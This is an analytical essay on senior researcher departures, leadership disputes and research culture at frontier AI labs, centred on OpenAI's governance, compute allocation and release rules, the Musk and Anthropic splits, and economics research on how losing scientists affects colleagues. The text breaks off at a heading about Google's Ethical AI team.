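# Researcher departures, leadership disputes and research culture at AI labs

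## How frontier labs are run and what the terms mean

In July 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports that in May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups.

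Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Since 2018, several of them have lost senior researchers during or soon after a fight over who should run the company or what it should build. Outsiders follow these departures closely because some of those who left were responsible for testing models before release or finding out whether they behave as their makers intend. The effect of a departure depends on who makes the lab's decisions, and the person who left may never have been one of those people.

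### Who decides

OpenAI has made more of its arrangements public than most labs have, and many of the disputes took place there. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls a for-profit company, OpenAI Group, which is legally required to advance a stated mission. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and can replace any of them at any time.

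The nonprofit's directors formally have authority over the chief executive, but the two boards have nearly the same members, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, sits on both. When the structure took effect in October 2025, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI committed to having a second such director within a year. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of the restructuring, pointed out in September 2026 that OpenAI had not yet done so.

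A board's strongest power is to appoint and dismiss the chief executive, who sets the strategy and the budget. Research heads turn the strategy into a list of projects. At OpenAI in early 2026, the research heads were the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the chief research officer, Mark Chen. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI group work differently because each belongs to a much larger listed company, whose chief executive can settle a dispute over direction without consulting anyone in the lab.

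### Compute, publication and release

Most researchers never deal with their lab's board, but leadership disputes affect their work through decisions about computing power, what they may publish and which models the lab releases.

Training and testing models takes many specialised chips, and no lab has enough for every project its researchers propose. Compute allocation, which means deciding how much each team may use, therefore determines which ideas researchers can try. The Hans India's *OpenAI Faces Senior Talent Exodus as Focus Shifts Sharply Toward ChatGPT* relays a Financial Times report on this process at OpenAI around the start of 2026. Researchers had to ask senior leaders for computing "credits" before starting a project. Ten current and former employees said that teams outside the main language-model work were often refused or given too little to establish whether their idea worked.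 Getting too little may be worse than getting none, because the project then produces weak results that count against its next request.

Half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never gave the team the fifth of its compute that it had promised. Monitoring models for safety also takes compute away from other work. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the monitoring that OpenAI introduced in summer 2026 at about 20%.

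Permission to publish gets less attention. A university researcher can usually submit a paper when she thinks it is ready. At a company, managers may read it first and hold it back because it would help a competitor, embarrass the company or teach readers to do something dangerous. Outsiders can rarely tell which reason applied, and the author may not know either. When managers refuse, she loses a chance to show people elsewhere what she can do. If the paper is about safety, other labs can't check or use the result.

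Release approval is the most formal of these decisions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Staff test a model for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the automation of AI research. They send their reports to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that estimates the risk remaining after safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides, and may accept the remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

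The advisory group has little independence under these rules. The company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, appoints its chair, and can decide without it. Under the framework, the group explicitly cannot "filibuster". Kolter's committee has more independence. Not For Private Gain quotes his testimony in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more data had held up others, and that it had met no pushback. This is the chair's own account, and it doesn't identify the models or give the reasons, but he gave it in court and it is the best evidence so far that anyone outside management has slowed a release at OpenAI.

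OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes two safety reviews that the company had added by November 2026, one before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, but this wording leaves open when such a review is required.

### What gives researchers leverage, and what holds them

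Few people have trained a model at the largest scale, because few companies can pay for a training run that large. Much of what these people know is not written down, such as which promising ideas failed and why, or how to tell a run that is going wrong from one that is merely slow. A rival that hires one of them gets knowledge it could not get from papers, and the lab that loses the researcher cannot find a replacement by advertising the job. So managers have to take a senior researcher's threat to resign seriously, while most firms don't have to do this for most employees.

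Pay gives senior staff a reason to stay. Labs pay them partly in company shares or similar units, which they earn over several years. The earned part is called vested equity, and anyone who leaves early normally gives up the rest. While a company remains private, staff can sell their shares only when the company arranges or permits a sale. The sums are large. At its restructuring in October 2025, OpenAI valued the Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion. At that valuation, the 47% held by current and former employees and investors was worth roughly $235 billion, though OpenAI does not separate the employees' part from the investors'. OpenAI was preparing for a stock-market listing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI sees executive departures amid enterprise pivot, pullback from ‘side quests’* (2026). A listing would let staff sell more freely and so weaken one reason for staying.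 Exit contracts have at times also made keeping vested equity conditional on a promise not to criticise the company.

Many researchers also joined because they believed in a lab's mission. They stay despite offers of higher pay while they think the lab still pursues that mission, but the same belief gives them a reason to leave once they think it no longer does. People also stay for the group they work with, and when its leader resigns they start answering recruiters' messages. Researchers who study organisations call this turnover contagion, meaning that one person's departure or job search makes colleagues more likely to leave.

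### Talent flight, disputes, morale and safety work

Talent flight means departures so numerous, senior or close together that they reduce what a research group can do. The number alone is not enough to identify it, because a company of several thousand can lose fifty people in a month and carry on, while a group of eight may stop functioning when two leave.

Departures on the same day can have different causes. Three senior people, Kevin Weil, Bill Peebles and Srinivas Narayanan, announced on 17 April 2026 that they were leaving OpenAI, according to the Indian Express. The company was folding Weil's science group into other teams and had already closed Sora, the video generator that Peebles had built. Narayanan, who ran technology for business applications, reportedly wanted more time with his family and had told the leadership at the start of the month. None of their published remarks attacked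 the company's leaders, though Peebles's comment that a research lab thrives only by "cultivating entropy" sounds like a mild complaint about OpenAI's new focus.

In a planned exit, someone leaves for their own reasons and usually arranges it with the employer beforehand. Infobae's *Cómo el temor a una IA fuera de control* (2026) gives the example of Brad Lightcap, who stepped down as OpenAI's chief operating officer in April 2026, announced four months later that he would leave to start a company, and publicly expressed confidence in OpenAI. In a protest exit, such as Leike's, the person leaves because of an objection. Quartz quoted Leike as writing that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time". Sutskever's exit is harder to classify because he blamed no specific conflict over safety when he left, but soon founded a company whose declared aim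 is safe superintelligence. A dismissal is neither a planned exit nor a protest exit, even when it follows an open dispute. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) covers one such dismissal, in October 2026.

A leadership dispute is an open conflict among founders, directors, executives or senior researchers over who runs a lab or what its direction should be. A disagreement between two scientists about a method becomes a leadership dispute once the answer decides how the lab allocates its computing chips and one of them has the power to refuse the other.

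Morale is harder to observe. It means staff members' confidence in the lab's leaders and aims, and their willingness to stay and put in effort. Open disagreement is poor evidence of low morale, because people tend to argue with leaders who they think might listen, but journalists often rely on it. Staff who stay quiet may be content, or there may be a chilling effect, where they say less than they otherwise would because they fear the consequences. What people say about their own standing is better evidence. In the Hans India's retelling, a former senior employee recalled that the teams behind OpenAI's image and video generators "always felt like a second-class citizen to the main bets", though this is one person's memory.

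Research culture means a lab's written and unwritten rules about what people study, who gets computing power, what they may publish and how they handle disagreement. It can change without morale falling. For example, a lab might stop publishing entirely, and its staff might still be happy if its products sell and its shares rise.

Safety-relevant work covers research on making models behave as intended, tests before release, monitoring, and the authority to delay or stop a release. The first three need staff, while the authority needs a rule and somebody willing to use it, and a lab can lose the staff or the authority without losing the other. Fortune (2024) named eight researchers who left OpenAI in the months around the Superalignment team's end. The company lost their expertise, but their departure did not change anyone's right to hold back a model. One of the eight, the co-founder John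 Schulman, had also sat on the company's safety committee, so a single resignation can affect both staff and authority. The committee that Kolter chairs has the power to stop a release but may have little staff support. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company.

News reports often blur this difference. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, but OpenAI said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Whoever was right, the dispute was about staff, and the 2025 release rules were still in force.

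### Exit and voice

In a 1970 book, the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who see an organisation getting worse can leave, which he called exit, or stay and object, which he called voice. He first wrote mainly about customers and members, who can usually leave easily but need time and effort to object. In a later essay, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1980), he conceded that he had underrated how much leaving can sacrifice. A firm that has spent months teaching a supplier to make a special part loses that investment if it switches suppliers, so it has reason to complain first. Researchers with unvested shares and years of unwritten knowledge about one lab's systems are in much the same position.

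Hirschman also expected safety problems to bring out voice. He argued that buyers quietly abandon an ugly car but protest about a dangerous one, because some people find the effort of protesting rewarding when the public interest is at stake. He thought voice was most valuable when nobody yet knows how to provide what people want, because an objection carries detailed information that a silent departure almost entirely lacks. This describes the control of advanced AI rather well, since OpenAI wrote when it announced the Superalignment team that it had no solution for steering a superintelligent system.

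Managers may not even learn from exits that people are unhappy. Hirschman imagined dissatisfied customers moving among equally bad suppliers, each of which gains customers as fast as it loses them and so doesn't notice the dissatisfaction. Researchers moving in both directions between frontier labs could have the same effect.

No lab has solved the problem that the people who care most about quality tend to leave first. A researcher who resigns over a rushed release would probably have objected to the next one too. Her objections carry weight while she works at the lab because she could resign, and she loses that leverage when she leaves. She can still speak out afterward if her contract allows it, but she no longer sees the test results.

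Some observers think a resignation makes up for this by what it reveals. A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued that safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 were giving up perhaps the best place in the world to work on the problem they thought most important, and that they would do so only if the company had clearly abandoned its commitment to that work. It dismissed as implausible the alternative that OpenAI had sensibly closed an obsolete department whose heads were trying to stay relevant. The argument is weakest in assuming that the researchers gave up so much. A researcher gives up much less by leaving if a rival will pay her to continue the same work, and Leike joined Anthropic within weeks.

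### Why causes are hard to separate

A dispute, a change of strategy and a rival's offer often coincide, and any one of them could explain a departure. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, left OpenAI in January 2026 after seven years. According to the Hans India, he had repeatedly asked for more computing power to study how models could keep learning without forgetting, but leaders had turned him down. He had also reached a standoff with Pachocki, who considered the existing language-model design more promising. OpenAI was changing its strategy too. A month before Tworek left, Altman had issued a "code red" memo ordering teams to concentrate on ChatGPT, after Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI on important benchmarks. Andrea Vallone, who led research on model policy, left around the same time. Two people familiar with her exit said that OpenAI had given her an "impossible" task, protecting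 users who were becoming emotionally attached to ChatGPT, but she also had a job to go to at Anthropic.

Chen disputed that the company had turned away from research, and said that foundational work still used most of its computing power. If he is right, the change of strategy explains less of Tworek's departure, and his clash with Pachocki explains more. Tworek's own area may still have had too little computing power, even if foundational research as a whole had enough.

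Claims about what departures do to a lab have the same problem. If a safety team's research slows after several members resign, the resignations may have slowed it, or an earlier decision to favour products may have caused both. Knowing the dates helps only a little in separating these explanations. OpenAI said that it had begun to merge the Superalignment team into other groups "weeks" before Axios reported the team's end. If so, the public resignations did not cause the merger, but the merger may have prompted the resignations, or managers may have planned it knowing that the two leaders would leave.

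A better test would compare teams that had a dispute with teams that went through the same change of strategy without one, or people who left with people who stayed despite similar outside offers. The labs hold most of that information. Growth also distorts public counts of departures. If a lab doubles its staff and the departure rate stays the same, twice as many people will leave each year, even without a dispute.

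## What earlier studies found when scientists and team members leave

Economists who study universities also struggle to tell whether a departure caused a group's decline. When a well-known professor moves elsewhere and her old colleagues then publish less, the group may already have run out of good ideas, and she may have left because she noticed this before they did.

### Departures that nobody chose

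A few researchers avoided this problem by studying scientists who disappeared from their groups for reasons unrelated to how the work was going. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) used sudden deaths. From 10,349 elite American life scientists, they selected those who died between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. They excluded deaths that colleagues could have anticipated, which left 112 scientists with 5,267 co-authors on the faculties of US medical schools.

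The co-authors' output would have changed anyway as they aged, so the economists matched nearly all of them to similar scientists whose own eminent co-author was still alive. The effect of the death is then the change in the bereaved group's output minus the change in the matched group's. Their model has roughly this form:

expected output = exp(β × D + controls)

Here D is 0 while the star is alive and 1 afterwards, and the controls cover the co-author's career age, the calendar year and anything fixed about the pair. They estimated β at −0.086, which is a fall of 8.2% (e^β − 1) in yearly publications, with each paper weighted by how often other scientists cite its journal. Leaving out papers written with the star, the fall was about 5%. To check the result, they gave the matched scientists made-up dates for a star's death and found an effect close to zero.

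The Nazi government's dismissals of 1933 were deliberate, but they targeted people for being Jewish or politically unwelcome. A physics department that lost four professors had not usually been doing worse physics than one that lost none. Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, relied on this to compare scientists who stayed in Germany, using data on all physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938.

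Dismissals at an AI company don't have this property. Managers choose whom to dismiss, and they may dismiss someone because a project is failing or because they have already decided to abandon it.

### Who loses output

Waldinger found that the dismissals, even of very good scientists, had no effect on the productivity of colleagues in the same department. This can be consistent with the 8% fall among American co-authors, because Waldinger studied people who shared a workplace, while Azoulay and his colleagues studied people who had written papers together, usually from different institutions. Only about 12% of those co-authors worked at the same institution as the star when the star died, and they did no worse than the rest.

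In another version of his paper, also called *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger looked at co-authors as well, and found that a professor's productivity depended strongly on the quality of his co-authors. Losing a co-author of average quality reduced a physicist's productivity by about 13% and a chemist's by about 16.5%. The two sets of results are mostly consistent, since an established professor gains little from sharing a building with a good scientist but a good deal from working with one.

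It is less clear which co-authors suffer most. Azoulay and colleagues found no significant extra loss among those who had worked with the star most often, but few pairs had written ten or more papers together, so the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a much larger loss. The average pair had also last published together nine years before the death. Most of these co-authors had lost a former collaborator, which may be quite different from losing the person who runs your current project.

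Shared subject matter better predicted the loss. For the quarter of co-authors whose work overlapped most with the star's, the estimates imply a fall of about 17%, compared with about 6.5% for the other co-authors, though the difference is only just statistically significant. Co-authors who had only appeared with the star in the middle of a long author list, where biologists put minor contributors, had no net loss.

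The economists interpreted this as the loss of a source of ideas. They also tested whether stars had mattered because they steered money and contacts towards their friends, and found little sign of this. Co-authors of stars with ties to the government's grant panels lost no more than other co-authors. The economists could not test every version of this explanation, such as influence over journal editors. The explanation matters a lot for AI labs, because a team that loses a senior person may mainly lose that person's ability to get it resources.

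The decline became statistically significant only three or four years after the death and showed no sign of reversing. Grief would presumably have caused an immediate drop, followed by a recovery. The effect was smaller for older co-authors and disappeared for those more than 25 years into their careers. Waldinger found something similar in Germany, where the quality of the local department was very important for PhD students but made no difference to professors. He attributed the difference to students not yet belonging to a professional network outside their university.

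Many researchers at AI labs are probably closer to the students in this respect. They may be as able as the professors, but they can't discuss their projects outside the company, and if managers hold back their papers, they have few chances to find collaborators elsewhere, so their network is mostly their coworkers.

### Who takes over the subject

A star scientist's death might hurt her co-authors but still help her field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined what happened to the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, about 40% of them suddenly. The economists defined 3,076 narrow subfields around papers the scientists had led in their last five years, using an algorithm that groups papers by content, regardless of who cites or works with whom. They then compared these subfields with similar ones whose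 stars were still alive.

After the death, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, and people who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. The collaborators had accounted for only about a tenth of the papers, so total activity rose slightly, though too little to distinguish from no change. The 20.7% drop is much larger than the 8% in the earlier study partly because it counts only papers in the star's own subfields, and some collaborators presumably kept publishing on other subjects.

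The newcomers were mostly outsiders to the subfield rather than the star's old rivals. They worked on its central questions but cited more recent work, little of it by the star. Their papers were also disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Hardly any of the stars had been in a position to keep them out, since only three of the 452 had sat on grant panels in their last five years and another three had edited journals. The economists think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge someone so eminent, and entry was indeed concentrated in fields that had lost an especially accomplished scientist. Entry was lower where the star's collaborators still controlled much of the funding, though several of these comparisons fall short of statistical significance.

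The newcomers' total output did not rise, so the extra papers replaced others they would have written in their old fields, and the gain for science was smaller than it may seem.

### Turnover in ordinary workplaces

Studies of ordinary firms cannot cleanly separate cause from effect, but they cover workplaces more like AI labs, with managers and salaries. In *Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance*, Hancock, Allen and colleagues (2013) pooled earlier results on whether firms that lose more staff do worse. The link with profits is tiny. John Boudreau noted in a summary for the business publication CFO that the correlation across 48 studies is −0.03, which accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in profits.

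Turnover was more closely related to outcomes that employees directly control. The correlation was −0.10 for customer service and −0.12 for quality and safety, though even −0.12 accounts for only about 1.4% of the variation. Safety here presumably means accidents and similar events, which is very different from testing whether an AI model will deceive its users. These correlations also don't show whether turnover worsens results or the reverse, since people leave badly run firms. And a turnover rate counts a new cashier and a head of research as one departure each, so it could easily miss the effect of a few senior departures.

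In *Turnover Contagion* (2009), Felps, Mitchell and colleagues studied whether an employee's decision to quit depended on their coworkers, using data from 45 branches of a regional bank and 1,038 departments of a hotel and catering business. They looked at whether coworkers were searching for other jobs and at coworkers' job embeddedness, meaning how strongly their relationships, their fit with the work and what they would lose by leaving tied them to their jobs. Both helped explain who quit, even after the researchers allowed for other characteristics of the individual and the group.

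I expect the same in a research group, but people in one branch also share a manager and a pay scale. If the manager is bad, they may all start looking for other jobs without influencing each other. Statistical controls reduce this problem but don't eliminate it.

*Persecution and Escape* (Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence of influence, again from the Nazi dismissals. Jewish academics lost their posts at different times for reasons outside their control. Those with more professional ties to people who emigrated in 1933 and 1934 were more likely to emigrate themselves, and the early émigrés helped them move to the same places. The study shows that people who have left can make it easier for others to follow. At an AI lab, a former team leader might do this by hiring her old team, even if morale had been fine. The study can't establish that a colleague's exit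 makes a contented person resign, because all these academics had already lost their jobs.

### Speaking up in teams

Departures are easier to observe than whether the people who stay still say what they think. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), the management scholar Amy Edmondson studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company. She used the term psychological safety for a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a decision, without being punished or humiliated. Teams with more psychological safety asked for more feedback and discussed their errors more, and teams that did so tended to perform better. Teams whose leaders supported and coached them more also tended to have more psychological safety.

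Edmondson compared teams within one company and did not follow them through a leader's departure, so her study can only suggest what happens at a lab when a respected researcher objects to a release and is gone a month later. Colleagues may become less willing to object, because they have seen what can happen to someone who does and may have lost the leader who made it feel safe. The departure could also have the opposite effect, by convincing the people who remain that the problem is serious, or that they have to raise it now because the person who used to raise it has left.

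### Four predictions for a lab

If AI labs work like the groups in these studies, four things should happen after a senior researcher leaves:

1. Her close collaborators, especially those who work on the same problems, produce less than comparable colleagues do.
2. Exits cluster in her team and among her collaborators.
3. The people who remain raise fewer concerns.
4. Newcomers open lines of work that her group had not pursued.

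Each of these could appear to come true for the wrong reason. Exits, for example, can cluster by chance. If a lab has 1,000 researchers in teams of eight, and one in ten leaves each year and is replaced, about three of the 125 teams will lose two or more people in the same month at some point in the year, even if nobody influences anybody. Journalists will write about those three teams. A fair test has to compare the number of clusters with the number expected by chance, and then check where people went. It suggests recruitment if colleagues follow the first leaver to the same employer, and a problem at the lab if they scatter. But a rival offering very high pay could also attract each member of a team separately.

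If a lab's most persistent critic resigns, the number of objections falls even when nobody else has become more cautious about raising concerns. The count therefore has to track the same people before and after the departure. It also has to include objections made inside the company, which outsiders seldom see. Open letters are a poor substitute, since staff may write them because they have given up on raising concerns internally.

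A test of output has to distinguish people who do less from people whom managers have moved to other work. When a professor dies, no one at the university decides that the field should change direction, but at a lab, the manager who won a dispute may hire newcomers to do exactly what the departed researcher opposed. Their work would then result from the dispute and would not show whether the researcher's presence had discouraged anyone. Newcomers proposing work that neither side had argued for would be better evidence.

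### Where labs differ

Unlike a scientist who dies, a researcher who leaves a lab usually carries on working at a rival. Her old colleagues may lose access to her thinking because she can no longer discuss her work with them, but the field doesn't, and it may even gain. Moser, Voena and Waldinger, in *German Jewish Emigrés and U.S. Invention*, compared American patents in the research fields of émigré German Jewish chemists with those in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting by US inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields, mainly because new researchers entered them. A safety researcher's resignation could therefore weaken safety research at one lab and strengthen it across the industry. Whether that is better overall depends on which lab has the more dangerous models, and on whether anyone still at the lab she left can delay a release.

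The American co-authors' decline also took three or four years to become clear, and many of the best-known lab departures date from 2024 or later, so their effects may not be visible yet. AI research moves faster than biology, so the effects may appear sooner, but nobody has measured how much sooner. They would still be hard to detect at a single lab, because it took thousands of co-authors to detect a fall of 5 to 8%, and a lab has far fewer people and publishes only part of their work. If a research group collapses after one person leaves, the cause is probably something larger than the loss of that person's ideas, such as several more departures or a decision to close the project.

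Computing power may be the biggest difference. More than half of the American co-authors had led projects on major government grants, so they did not usually lose the funding to work when they lost a star. A researcher at an AI lab has no independent supply of computing power. If her team leader was the one who could get chips from senior management, his resignation may stop her experiments within weeks. Her output would fall, as the first prediction requires, but giving the team its chips back would repair the damage, whereas the damage from a star's death could not be repaired that way.

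Access to equipment also affects who can come in after a departure. In their study of subfields, Azoulay and colleagues warned that where research needs expensive, specialised equipment, the rules governing access to it probably favour insiders as successors. They could check this only roughly, by looking separately at subfields that depend on large clinical trials, where the estimates were similar but imprecise. They also left open whether their results apply to industrial research. While a biologist needed a grant and some confidence to enter the field of a star scientist who had died, a newcomer at a frontier lab needs an allocation of chips from the same managers who ran the lab before the departure.

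## Splits at OpenAI and Google, 2018 to 2021

OpenAI's first leadership dispute began with a request for chips. In July 2017 the lab was a nonprofit with 55 employees, and Elon Musk was its main donor. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, believed progress depended on running very large experiments quickly. He wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, which he thought would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year. He warned Musk that spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially, and donations could not cover that growth for long. Musk, Sutskever and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, agreed that summer that OpenAI needed a for-profit company, but they could not agree on who would control it.

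### Musk's exit from OpenAI

Much of their correspondence became public because Musk later sued OpenAI, accusing it of betraying its charitable purpose. Some of the emails were court exhibits, and OpenAI (2024) published others in a post. As the defendant, OpenAI had a strong incentive to choose emails that made Musk look bad, though several are also unflattering to its own leaders.

In September 2017 Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". He expected this to change quickly as the board grew, and put his influence on a sixteen-seat board at 25%. Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, told Brockman that Musk sounded fairly firm about owning 50 to 60% of the shares. Musk also wanted to be chief executive.

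Brockman and Sutskever replied on 20 September that these terms could leave Musk with absolute control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at any intellectual task. Musk had told them he didn't want such control, but he had also insisted on being chief executive, a job he said he hated. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* points out that they distrusted Sam Altman too. In the same email, they asked Altman whether AGI was really his main motivation and complained that his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing.

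They also admitted that they had kept these worries to themselves for fear of losing both men as partners, and that the prospect of making money in two or three years had made them careless about control. This is unusually direct evidence of a chilling effect. If a lab's chief scientist and co-founder were afraid to object to its main donor, junior staff probably found it even harder.

Musk answered nine minutes later that discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. According to an earlier post by OpenAI, Reid Hoffman, another backer, made up the lost funding. Musk then proposed making the lab part of Tesla. At the end of January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and he resigned in February.

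The two sides still disagreed about why Musk had left when the lawsuit came to trial in 2026. Delouya, Gold and Maruf (2026), in *Elon Musk’s courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week*, report that Musk said he had left to focus on his other companies, while OpenAI's lawyer suggested that he had left because the others refused him sole control. Altman said Musk had lost confidence in OpenAI. In his January email, Musk complained about OpenAI's management and about having less influence than people assumed, which fits the last two explanations better than his own. His own account has some support, since he told staff at his farewell meeting that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict doesn't settle why he left, because the case was about whether OpenAI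 had wronged him.

Altman also testified that Musk had "demotivated" important researchers by ranking their accomplishments, and that morale rose when Musk left, according to *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026). A Wall Street Journal investigation by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, republished by To Vima, independently supports the first claim. It reports that in 2017 Musk had Brockman and Sutskever list every employee's contributions, and that between 10 and 20% of the 60 staff then lost their jobs.

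The claim about morale is less well supported. According to the same investigation, Altman and Dario Amodei, a researcher who had joined in 2016, agreed after Musk left that employees had no faith in Brockman and Sutskever because of the layoffs. Staff may have been glad that Musk left but still distrusted the people who had drawn up his list.

Mint's *The messy courtroom drama over AI’s biggest breakup* reports that Joshua Achiam, then an intern, challenged Musk over AI safety at an OpenAI company meeting. Musk called him a "jackass", and colleagues including Amodei gave Achiam a golden trophy of a donkey's backside. Achiam later became OpenAI's chief futurist.

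Musk's exit had little visible effect on the research. In December 2018 Altman sent him an update on the video-game and robot-hand projects, which had already been under way in 2017, and on fast progress in language. OpenAI's finances changed much more. Altman was arranging to move the lab's computing from Google to Microsoft, and in March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit arm with a cap on investors' returns. Musk had agreed to a for-profit before he left, so his departure didn't cause that change. But ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* traces Altman's rise to chief executive to that power struggle, and the next split was over Altman's leadership.

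### The departures that founded Anthropic

According to Hagey and Jin, Amodei agreed to stay in 2018 on condition that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, which Altman promised. Amodei then discovered that Altman had also told them they could fire him if they thought he was doing a bad job.

By 2020 Amodei was vice-president of research and set the lab's research direction together with Sutskever. He had led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that made OpenAI well known. His sister Daniela was vice-president of safety and policy. They left at the end of the year, and nearly a dozen colleagues left with them or in the following weeks to start Anthropic.

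The group came from several teams. Tom Brown was the first author of the GPT-3 paper, and Sam McCandlish and Tom Henighan had studied how models improve as they get larger. Chris Olah led research into what happens inside a model, and Jack Clark ran policy. Ben Mann, Nicholas Joseph and Amanda Askell also joined. Together they could train a large model, study it and explain it to a government, so they could restart most of the programme somewhere else. Others who left that winter did not join the group. Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models, left in January 2021 and founded a separate nonprofit.

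Both sides were polite in public. OpenAI (2020) announced that the new project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Amodei thanked Altman in front of staff and told them that everyone shared the goal of safe AGI. These statements are poor evidence of motive, particularly because the people leaving were negotiating their exit through lawyers. A long memo that Amodei wrote in his last weeks is more informative. He contrasted "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, with "public-good" companies, which do safety research and address the wider dangers and opportunities of AGI. He put OpenAI in the first group and thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

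He has since emphasised trust more. In an interview that The Decoder summarised, he said he left because he doubted the leaders' sincerity, not because of technical disagreements. He had led the GPT-3 project, but people above him decided on governance, safety studies and how to release models. In June 2026 he told Bloomberg there was no point arguing with people when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them", as Business Today (2026) reported.

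People often describe the split at OpenAI as a dispute over safety, and safety was part of it. In 2017, Brockman suggested that OpenAI could sell AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, which included Russia and China. Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered resigning, but he stayed for three more years.

The fights of those three years were mostly about status and personal dislike. Brockman wanted to work on the language models, and Dario Amodei was determined to keep him out, though it is hard to see how that would have made GPT-3 any safer. Daniela Amodei, who co-led the project with the researcher Alec Radford, offered to step down rather than let Brockman join. Her brother told a staff meeting that Radford didn't want to work with Brockman, which mortified Radford. Dario was also angry that nobody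 had told him about a meeting with Barack Obama, and felt that Altman played down his contributions. At a meeting in 2020, Altman accused the siblings of encouraging colleagues to send the board complaints about him. They denied it, and the meeting ended in shouting.

Amodei's terms for staying may be the best clue to his priorities. When Altman came to his house to ask him not to leave, Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. He didn't ask for more safety staff or a slower release schedule. Still, someone might well ask to report to the board either because they didn't trust the chief executive with a dangerous technology or because they simply wanted more power. Brockman and Sutskever had themselves treated control of the company as a safety question when they refused to let Musk run it.

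The memo and the dates give the commercial explanation some support, since OpenAI launched its first commercial product in mid-2020. It can't be the whole explanation, because Amodei wanted a quarter of the ideal company's work to be commercial. Anthropic has since moved much further toward commercial work. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, describes Amodei acknowledging how hard it is to balance safety with commercial pressure. This suggests that a new company could not escape the pressure he had objected to at OpenAI, though it doesn't prove that he was insincere in 2020.

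Overall, distrust of the leaders best explains the departures. It appears in Amodei's later accounts and in what current and former employees of both companies told Hagey and Jin. It had begun by 2018, before OpenAI had anything to sell. Concerns about safety made that distrust matter more. The safety explanation also warrants some caution because Anthropic has a commercial interest in it. Its staff refer internally to a strategy of presenting the company as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals.

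### How OpenAI rebuilt its alignment work

OpenAI responded by moving safety closer to its products. Mira Murati, who had overseen the launch of its commercial service, became senior vice-president of research, product and partnerships, and Altman described safety as a key part of her job. In contrast to Amodei's memo, Murati reasoned that putting models into products people already used would teach the company how to deploy them safely.

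In early 2021 Jan Leike joined OpenAI from DeepMind to lead the alignment team, which worked on making models behave as people intend. A year later OpenAI released InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 much better at following instructions, which it had trained using reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of answers from a model. Researchers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, then adjust the first model so that its answers score well on those predictions. Testers preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model a hundred times its size.

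According to his website, Amodei was one of the inventors of this method. OpenAI could still use it after he left, because he and his colleagues had published how it worked and other people who knew it had stayed. The departures therefore did less damage to alignment research at OpenAI than the list of names suggests. They may have had more effect on who could object to a release, because the company lost its heads of research and of safety policy in the same month.

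### Google's Ethical AI team

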